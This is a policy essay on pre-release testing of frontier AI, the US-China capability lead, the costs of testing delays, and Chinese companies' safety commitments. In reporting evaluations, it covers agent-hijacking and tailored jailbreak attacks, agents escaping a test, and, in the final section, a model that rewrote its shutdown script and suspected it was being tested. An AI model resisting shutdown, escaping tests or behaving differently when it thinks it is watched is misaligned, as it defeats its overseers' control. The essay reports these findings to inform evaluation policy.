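The best tested models remain ahead of the substitutes, so their refusals still deny attackers the most capable help. In the July 2026 comparison, the most serious outcome was an attack that could run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap. Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4 per cent on the same benchmark and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. Given six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

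This kind of lead gives the most protection to the best-defended targets. A bank or power company with good defences may be safe from GLM-5.3 but not from Mythos 5 without safeguards, while a dentist's office with an unpatched server benefits little from the difference between the two models.

The lead may not be as large in biology, because UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI's figures are weak evidence that it is smaller. On a set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 83.0, while on the benchmark for building software attacks they scored 21.4 and 57.2. The evidence is weak because the science questions covered general physics, chemistry and biology, not weapons. If the lead is smaller in biology, someone looking for biological help gives up less by switching to a foreign model than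 a hacker does.

Even a temporary lead helps defenders if they know about it in time. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They think similar abilities became available in a model anyone can download with GLM-5.3. Its weights came out at the end of August, so the defenders had a little under five months. UK AISI calls this kind of gap an "adaptation buffer".

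A longer buffer prevents more harm. Suppose that defenders need a year to fix the vulnerabilities that a new hacking model can find, and that attackers with the model would do equal harm each month until then. If developers keep the model out of attackers' hands for nine months, until an open-weight equivalent appears, they prevent three quarters of the harm. If the equivalent appears after four months, they prevent only a third. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why UK AISI's finding that the gap has shrunk is worrying.

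The extra time also helps only if defenders use it to repair vulnerabilities, and a small firm may not install a repair for months after it comes out. Still, this seems the best reply to the objection, because it holds even though attackers will switch to untested foreign models. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview only because it knew before the release what the model could do. If it had found out afterwards, a restriction would have come too late, whatever Chinese developers were doing.

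### Testing other countries' models

A country can test a rival's models without waiting for the rival to do it. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from a public website and ran them on rented servers, without needing permission from anyone in Beijing. Countries without a leading AI developer can do this too, as Japan did when it evaluated GLM-5.3.

Officials can use the results to warn the operators of hospitals and power grids about what attackers can now do, and defenders can use the same model to look for flaws in their own systems. American companies that run Chinese models also learn which ones an outsider could turn against them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks meant to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, and none succeeded. When CAISI developed attacks specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than the other open-weight models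 but worse than the American closed ones.

Testers can't get the faults they find in a foreign model repaired the way they can at home. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them for every user within a day. If Z.ai published a better version of GLM-5.3, attackers would keep using the old one. Testing foreign models therefore helps a country prepare for harm, while testing its own models can prevent some of it. Both kinds of testing are useful even if the rival doesn't cooperate, and testing foreign models is more useful when the rival's own tests are poor.

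Just Security has published a proposal for testing foreign models, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has called for assessments within 72 hours. The US framework's reported exemption for open models would exclude GLM-5.3 and every other model in CAISI's series on China. CAISI has kept testing these models, and despite the reported pause in its public reports, it published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September. Officials decide whether this testing continues, and the reported framework sets no deadline for it.

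CAISI has been slower than CNAS would like. It dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. Its GLM-5.3 assessment came 34 days after the announcement and about three weeks after the weights came out. The Kimi K3 test took only a week, but the haste made the institutes' estimate of the model's overall hacking ability less certain than those for other models. They based the estimate on a single benchmark, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

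Three days is enough to run automated hacking tests but not a trial like the one in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. A 72-hour deadline would therefore produce a quick warning about cyberattacks but very little about biological weapons. The warning would be most useful if it came between a model's announcement and the release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Z.ai left two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and releasing its weights, so testers who had access from the first day and finished in 72 hours could have given defenders 11 days' notice.

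## Whether testing costs a country its lead

If American developers hold each new model back for a month of tests and Chinese developers don't, the Chinese developers gain a month. Opponents of testing argue that the United States can't spare that month. They think *v*, which in the payoff calculation is the value a country loses with each month of delay, is large enough to outweigh the harm that tests prevent.

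The argument is strongest if progress in AI speeds up further progress. Developers now use their best models to help build the next ones, so a company that gets a better model sooner can also start improving on it sooner. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined this effect. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), abilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. The estimate is rough, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if it is even roughly right, a gap of a few weeks could grow into a large difference in ability, and a country that lost its lead would keep falling further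 behind. Losing customers to a rival has a similar effect, because they help pay for the rival's next computers.

According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, President Trump revoked President Biden's requirement that AI companies share their safety test results because he thought it would slow innovation and hand the lead to China. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, has a similar worry about government sign-off before release, which he calls "exactly the kind of bureaucratic bottleneck that slows innovation and invites political capture". Treasury Secretary Bessent made the same argument when he said that America can't pause because China won't.

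Many supporters of testing also want the United States to stay ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower progress, but he also insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Loesel warns of bottlenecks but backs voluntary tests by CAISI a few weeks before release. The two sides mostly disagree about what kind of delay testing causes and how much.

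### Four different costs

People who say that testing slows a country down may have any of four costs in mind:

- Staff and computing. Somebody has to run the tests and pay for the computers. This is the direct cost, *c*.
- Delay to public release. Customers get the model later, and the developer starts earning from it later.
- Delay to internal use. The developer's own researchers have to wait before they can use the new model to write code and run experiments.
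- Delay to training. The developer postpones work on the next model.

Testing a model before release costs money and may delay the release, but it needn't affect internal use or training. While testers examine the finished model, its developer can keep using it and start building its successor.

Release delays don't add up from one model to the next if the company keeps training during the tests. If it holds each of six successive models for 30 days, the public gets the sixth one 30 days late. If it instead stops all training for 30 days before each model, the sixth is 180 days late, which would use up the whole American lead by a common estimate. So a week of testing before each release gives a rival one week in total, however many models the country tests.

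Delaying internal use causes a loss somewhere in between, because researchers can still use the previous model. If a new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the old one did, withholding it from researchers for 30 days loses them about three days of progress. If it makes research 50 per cent faster, they lose ten days. These losses build up, because each new model starts from a point slightly behind where it would have been.

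Extending tests to cover internal use may still be worthwhile, because a release test comes too late for faults in a model that its developer already uses in-house. But the extension reduces the country's lead more than a release test does.

### How much of a test is really delay

A month of government testing usually delays a launch by less than a month, because the developer has other work to do before release, such as running its own tests, adjusting its filters, setting up servers and writing documentation for customers. The June 2026 executive order, as reproduced in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), offers the government access for "up to 30 days" and doesn't tell the developer to stop work in the meantime. The launch is delayed only if the tests outlast the other preparations or reveal a fault that needs fixing,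 and the country should want that delay if the fault is serious.

The review can overlap only partly with the developer's other work before launch. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so a company that wants its partners to have a month as well needs a nearly finished model two months before launch. Officials also prefer to test a model close to its final form, when less of the other work remains to be done alongside the review. TechTarget (2026) warned that the review could still delay releases, and that corporate technology chiefs might need to rethink their plans and contracts.

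Developers' release schedules make a long review harder. R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, compared with about 170 days in 2023. At that pace, a 30-day review would end before the company's next release, but a 90-day review would leave each company with nearly two models under review at a time, on average. If all five of CAISI's partners released that often and submitted every model, CAISI would be reviewing about three models at any time with a 30-day review and about nine with a 90-day one. A small institute could easily fall behind, and the resulting queue would delay releases without making anyone safer.

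The remedy for the delay is to hire more testers, who cost little compared with waiting. In the worked example from the payoff argument, the tests cost 1 and a month's delay costs 10 if the rival also tests or 20 if it doesn't. Doubling the testing budget would recover its cost if it shortened the delay by three days in the first case, or by a day and a half in the second.

### The delays of 2026

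The objection that testing could put a country behind its rivals has already changed American policy. According to BGR, Trump rejected an earlier version of his executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. In public Trump said only that he disliked "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The reported reason was that the draft would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026). The draft would reportedly have asked developers for up to 90 days of access before release, while the version Trump signed on June 2 asks for up to 30.

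China therefore seems to have had considerable influence on how much testing the United States asked for, but not on whether it asked for any. The payoff calculation predicts this when later weeks of testing catch fewer faults than the first ones. Both figures are upper limits in a voluntary scheme, so neither shows how long any model waited.

Two American companies did have releases interrupted or restricted that month, and only one of the cases had much to do with testing.

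The Commerce Department's export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 19 days, from June 12 to July 1. Fable 5 had already been on general release for three days, so pre-release testing did not cause the interruption. If anything, the episode supports earlier testing, because a government that had examined the safeguards before the June 9 release might have settled the dispute over them before any customer depended on the model.

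OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a closer case. Two White House offices asked the company to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later". Testing did cause part of that delay, but it was improvised because the framework didn't exist yet. Officials had already been able to preview the model's abilities, so an agreed timetable might have got the same tests done before the planned launch date.

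CAISI needed between one and five weeks for its published assessments of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which gives a rough idea of how long a test takes. That includes time for writing up and publishing the results, which a private warning to a developer wouldn't need. But CAISI took no part in repairing those models, and repairs can take longer than tests. Based on these figures, 30 days seems to be enough for a useful examination of hacking ability. The figures are a much weaker guide to biology, where a trial with human volunteers can take months.

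### Comparing the delay with the lead

Recent estimates of the American lead over China cluster around six months. In a September New York Times article, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, Volz and Metz (2026) give that as the usual view among Western experts. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates six to nine months in *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. The gap is smaller in some areas. In hacking, for example, UK AISI measured a gap of only four to seven months between open-weight models and the best closed ones.

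Chinese state media prefer to compare how well the two countries' best models perform. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that this gap had shrunk to about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because two models can get nearly the same score on a test that is easy for both, even if one came out half a year earlier.

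A separate way to judge a delay is to ask how much better models get while everyone waits. METR tracks this with what it calls a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, or just under 110 days. Thirty days is 0.27 of a doubling, and

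2^0.27 ≈ 1.21

so task length grows by about 21 per cent in a month. The table applies both measures to the delays of 2026, including two that Anthropic imposed on itself.

| Delay | Length | Where it came from | Share of a six-month lead | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Company policy | 8% | 9% |
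| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | Export controls | 10% | 13% |
| Government access, signed order | Up to 30 days | Testing | 16% | 21% |
| Later start to training Anthropic's next model | At least 42 days | Company policy | 23% | 30% |
| Government access, early draft | Up to 90 days | Testing | 49% | 77% |

The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November. On METR's trend, the best models a month earlier would manage tasks of about 22 hours, and those six months earlier about eight and a half. An American public that gets its models 30 days late would therefore still be well ahead of one that gets them six months late. A 90-day delay would leave a much smaller margin, 15 hours against eight and a half, and would use up most of the lead if that lead were only four months.

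The trend looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, recalculated it under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. That would put monthly growth between about 19 and 23 per cent. The horizons are less certain, and one kind of error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

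The trend's effect on national power is harder to judge. METR's tasks are largely about software, and progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Models do worse at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A model that handles tasks 21 per cent longer could be much more valuable to a bank or an army if it crosses a threshold, such as finding flaws that no earlier model could find, but hardly more valuable if it doesn't.

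The 21 per cent is also the difference in what the public can use, since a release test doesn't set back the models the developer has internally. The government and some partners also get the model early. So the delay somewhat reduces sales and everyday productivity but has very little effect on defence, where people usually think a lost lead would be most dangerous.

Two other points weaken the argument that a country must release its models early to keep its lead. Chinese companies appear to learn partly from American models, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, among the pressures on them. Nobody can distil a model from its public answers until it is released, so a later release may delay the follower too. The American lead also depends heavily on computing power, which a month of testing doesn't reduce. Wang estimates that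 the United States has about seven times as much as China.

Price may matter more to customers than a month's delay. R&D World reports that DeepSeek charges about $0.87 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) for V4-Pro, while OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.5. A business that finds the Chinese model good enough can already switch and pay less than a thirtieth as much per token, whether or not the next American model arrives on time.

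On these numbers, a 30-day release test shortens the lead by perhaps a ninth to a quarter, once, and only in public models. That is a real loss, and larger than one would expect from Wilson's comparison of testing costs with training costs, but it is too small to support the claim that testing gives up the lead. Critics of the 90-day draft, however, had a reasonable case.

### Slowing down on purpose

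Some people in the AI industry now see a slower pace as a benefit. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the letter, explained that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown in which progress would still be much faster than it was at the time.

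In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The November sequel proposes a law. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the law would require risk assessments and outside audits, put evaluators inside companies, let the government block training or releases, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither possible nor desirable.

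Anthropic has begun to do some of this alone. It will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve future ones, and has moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one model. Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

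A 60-to-90-day wait before internal use goes well beyond testing, and its delays add up from model to model. If each new model makes research 50 per cent faster, the country loses 20 to 30 days of progress per model, and a rival that doesn't wait could erase a six-month lead in six to nine models. If each makes research only 10 per cent faster, the loss is five to eight days and the lead lasts far longer. The wait should reduce the danger of AI that improves itself faster than people can follow, but an American wait can't remove that danger if a Chinese company takes the same step without one. This is the situation in the race models, where both countries suffer the catastrophe whichever one causes it. A country can reasonably adopt release tests without considering what its rival will do, but it has to consider this when deciding on a long wait before internal use.

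*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises and endorses Amodei's reply, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The main example is tighter controls on chips, and the September essay also asks Washington to seek coordination with Beijing. The reply is plausible for a wait of a few weeks, but it gets weaker as the wait lengthens and the lead shrinks. It also makes the policy depend on export controls that China may learn to get around.

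Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that the many businesses building small custom models can't. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he had asked in September why companies need the government's permission to slow down. Sacks thinks that safety is up to developers and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

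Fixed costs are a good argument against a law that makes every developer pay for audits and resident evaluators. They are a much weaker argument against free tests that a government institute runs on a handful of frontier models, which is one more reason to keep the two policies apart. As for the question about permission, Anthropic did slow down without it, but its 14 days are a quarter or less of what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the law should demand. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

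Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but distrusts the proposal because it comes from the company in the lead. Amodei might be sincere and still favour rules that preserve the companies' current ranking. This is an argument for having someone with no stake in the outcome run the tests and make the decisions that follow from them.

### Whether testing helps a country compete

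Some supporters go further and claim that testing makes a country more competitive. They argue that customers will prefer products they can trust, and that avoiding a disaster also avoids the backlash that would follow.

The evidence about trust is thin. Amodei reports that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals then became more interested in the same practice. He says only that customers "sometimes" behave similarly. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think it will help them get the job. Anthropic has done well commercially, but it also makes some of the best models, so its success doesn't show how much buyers will pay for caution. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei disclosed the delays, but one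 morning's price for a newly listed company is very weak evidence.

A stronger argument is that delay can protect a lead from theft. Anthropic postponed its training run mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A rival that stole the weights of the best American model would immediately close a six-month gap. Judged by the lead alone, a six-week delay for security work would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a theft by about 23 percentage points. That would be a large reduction for six weeks of work, and ordinary release tests don't secure the weights. But if they show that a model is unusually dangerous, its developer has a reason to guard it better.

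The claim about backlash is better supported. Alarm over Mythos led to the June executive order, and members of Congress demanded action after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while concealing the risks to minors. Wang, who wants the United States to pull further ahead of China, thinks Americans must first settle their fears about AI. If that is right, an accident that deepened those fears could reduce the lead more than a month of tests would.

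These cases show that frightening events lead to restrictions, but not that testing would have prevented the events, and the July event was itself a test that went wrong. Nor do they show that restrictions have reduced the United States' lead so far. VandeHei and Allen note that by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. The most expensive interruption for any American developer in 2026 may have been the 19 days when Anthropic's customers lost access to models they had already started using. A developer that finds a fault before launch at least avoids withdrawing a model from customers.

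## What Chinese companies promised in 2024 and what they have done

Delaying a release for testing puts an American developer at less of a disadvantage if its Chinese competitors also stop to test. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to do so. The promise was voluntary, and it is hard to tell how well they have kept it, partly because a company can test a model without telling anyone.

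The signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai). The English version uses legal names, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest". Moonshot AI was not among the first 17 signatories. The alliance is an industry body that takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the same ministry, drafted the commitments.

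### The six promises

The companies undertook to do the following:

1. Put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of AI safety, set "realistic" risk baselines, and take appropriate precautions with open-source projects.
2. Have red-teaming experts test models before each release or update.
3. Protect training data from tampering, encrypt users' data and control who can see it.
4. Attack their own computing infrastructure regularly to find weaknesses, and prepare for emergencies.
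5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Research the risks of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

The promises don't depend on what American companies or the American government do, so a signatory can't excuse itself from testing because OpenAI skipped a test. This fits the claim that testing is worthwhile whatever a rival does, although the companies give a different reason for making the promises. They write that "self-discipline commitments are key to earning the trust of the global community", which is an argument about reputation and sales.

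The second promise has two weaknesses. The companies agreed to focus their tests of large models on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. Such tests could catch a model that gives bad medical advice, but the promise doesn't mention weapons or hacking. The companies also didn't say what they would do if a model failed, so a developer could run every test, find a serious fault and still release the model on schedule without breaking the promise.

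Companies face no penalty for breaking the promises, but the ministry's backing gives them more weight than a similar American pledge would have. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that in 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge, which became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that signed in 2024 may therefore have expected the promises to become law eventually.

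### How they differ from the Seoul Commitments

Seven months earlier, 16 companies from several countries had made the promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Singer finds some of the wording identical and thinks the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. Both groups promised red-teaming, openness about what their models can and can't do, and internal safety teams, but the differences between the two sets of commitments matter more for testing.

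| | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only those that match or exceed the most advanced | AI models in general |
| Focus of testing | Severe and novel threats | Reasoning, reliability and performance in ordinary industries |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risk, with an explanation and examples | Baselines that each company sets for itself |
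| If safeguards can't keep risk within the limit | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Take it into account, as appropriate | No promise |
| Deadline | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Open-source projects | No specific promise | "Appropriate" precautions |

The biggest gap in the 2024 promises is that the companies did not commit to withholding dangerous models. Singer suggests that Chinese officials wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that fixed red lines might have looked like overregulation.

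The Chinese promises are better than the Seoul Commitments in one respect, because they also cover models less capable than the most advanced in the world. The Seoul Commitments cover only models as capable as the most advanced, so a developer several months behind could argue that they don't apply to it yet.

Three Chinese companies have signed both. Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original Seoul list, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025. Safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which began three days later, so the two new signatories had almost no time to write theirs. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after a Shanghai conference that July, judged that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. It also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

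### What Chinese law already requires

Companies in China must complete a security assessment and file a generative AI service with the authorities before launching it, according to CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. This system grew out of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI. The American testing framework, by contrast, is still voluntary.

Those tests mainly check content, however. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe what three of them heard in China that July, mostly around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Regulators still cared most about whether AI-generated content follows state rules and avoids politically sensitive topics, and paid comparatively little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. Developers generally treated safety as a matter of complying with the rules,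 which they already found burdensome, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

This concern with content extends to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested one such model, DeepSeek's R1, and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. They called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

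Each government decides for itself which harms to count when it weighs the payoffs of testing. A Chinese official may regard a chatbot that repeats banned political claims as a serious danger, and would then consider a test that catches it worth running whatever the United States does. China's rules are therefore good evidence that a state will test in its own interest without waiting for its rival, but they do little to show that self-interest will lead it to test for weapons, hacking or loss of control.

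The two kinds of test overlap somewhat, because a filter that blocks forbidden political content can also block instructions for making a bomb. But the legal duty applies when a service launches, so it suits a public chatbot better than weights that anyone can download.

Chinese testers, much like American ones, depend on developers' cooperation to test for the more dangerous abilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is government-backed and builds its own large models, may be the country's most capable evaluator. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it has legal power to demand access to other developers' models before release. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whose views ChinAI summarises, says the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."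 The signatories' promise to red-team every release therefore goes further than the law.

Chinese law also requires some useful practices besides content checks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, including incident reporting. American officials did not announce a duty to report security incidents until October 2026.

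Several people at the Shanghai conference blamed weak testing on US export controls. They told Graylin and colleagues that the controls on chips leave Chinese developers with less computing power for tests, which makes them more likely to cut corners. These people want the controls lifted, so their claim should be treated with caution. It is still plausible for a small company, because a chip running safety tests can't serve customers at the same time. A shortage of chips makes the direct cost, *c*, in the payoff calculation higher for a Chinese developer than for an American one.

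### The disclosures and restatement of 2025

In July 2025, seven months after the signing, 18 companies published accounts of how they were keeping their promises. CAICT counted 43 practices in them, including the structure of safety teams, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. If every company had reported one practice for each of the six promises, there would have been 108. CAICT presents the 43 as typical examples, so the companies may be doing more than they disclosed.

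The disclosures are better than none, but a company's description of its red-teaming doesn't show that it tested a particular model or what it found. CAICT lists independent testing to confirm the disclosures as a future goal for the industry. CAICT is also not impartial, since it drafted the promises, helps run the alliance that issued them and rates signatories' models. It thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help with its report. The number of signatories had risen to 22 by January 2026.

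A second set of promises came out on July 26, 2025, in the *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of existing universities and institutes that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CAICT led the work on the framework, which restates the commitments in the name of CnAISDA's members.

The new version adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation. It also expands the sixth, in which members now promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", but drops that promise's mention of research into "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. The promise to test models before release still lists the same five fields, from industry to law, so the added concern about misuse didn't change what the companies promised to test for.

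People disagree about what DeepSeek's part in the second round shows. AI Frontiers calls the company "conspicuously absent", which would be worrying because DeepSeek was then China's best-known developer. Others reply that the second text was a work plan that companies could not yet sign, and that DeepSeek was among those that had just disclosed their practices. The published text supports the first part of this reply because it lists no companies. DeepSeek's absence from it therefore means little, and what the company did later is more informative.

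### What the companies' models scored, and what they published

CAICT's tests show that Chinese evaluators look at more than political content. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from three signatories (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek) on how safely they handle computer code. According to CAICT, the test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The testers start with fragments of real open-source software and use 13 attack methods to write malicious requests.

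According to ChinAI, CAICT rated 15 models: one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The 11 medium and high ratings suggest that CAICT wasn't simply trying to flatter the developers. But it anonymised most of the reported results, so a customer would struggle to find out which models to avoid. The ratings don't show that any company broke its promise, because the companies had promised to test their models, not to reach a particular score.

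Registration for the 2026 round, which awards certificates, is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad rating can skip it. The tests may be becoming broader. CAICT's general safety benchmark began with content, data security and ethics, and the 2025 version added a category for frontier risks.

The evidence least favorable to the companies comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes the search.

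| | Releases | Share of all 857 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for that specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of those, result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |

These figures cover only published tests, and China Economic Review notes that the companies could have tested privately. A private test protects Chinese users just as well as a published one if the company acts on what it finds. Chinese companies must also complete a security assessment before they launch a public service, so at least some of the 813 models must have gone through a test whose results nobody published.

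The 3.6 per cent figure doesn't measure how often companies broke their promises either. The count starts in 2021, nearly four years before the promises were made, and two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, weren't among the first signatories. The fifth promise commits a company to explaining its models' limits and risks, which it can do without publishing test scores. A count of all releases may also include many small or specialised models that pose little danger, and the reported figures don't include American developers for comparison.

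Even so, nine results by launch is very few for companies that say they want to earn the world's trust, so outsiders can rarely check the most important promise. American and British government testers produced the hacking results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 that came out before the planned release of its weights.

### DeepSeek's outside assessment

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that specialises in AI safety, published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Few other Chinese models have had a detailed public assessment by an outside evaluator.

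DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, so it didn't depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and it says DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto its findings. An evaluator that wants more work still has some reason to favor its client. The testers also sent the model requests over the internet and studied its answers, without access to its inner workings.

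The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are much closer to the concerns of the American and British institutes than to China's content rules. The evaluators ran the model with and without guardrails (protections added around the model) and compared it with its April predecessor and three competitors: GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

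The testers found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a person find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safety had improved substantially since the April version, but it held up much less well against deliberate attack. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding the guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

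Without guardrails, DeepSeek's model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails, so the higher figure may be a better guide to how copies outside DeepSeek's control behave.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the model would do in real use. Concordia AI often saw signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and advises caution in interpreting the results. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and interfere with it more readily than it would in a real company.

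The assessment doesn't show that DeepSeek kept its promise to test before release. If "0813" means August 13, as it seems to, the results came out 15 weeks after that version of the model, though DeepSeek may have run its own tests earlier. Since DeepSeek can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, the assessment mostly helps the next version and anyone who adds guardrails after reading it.

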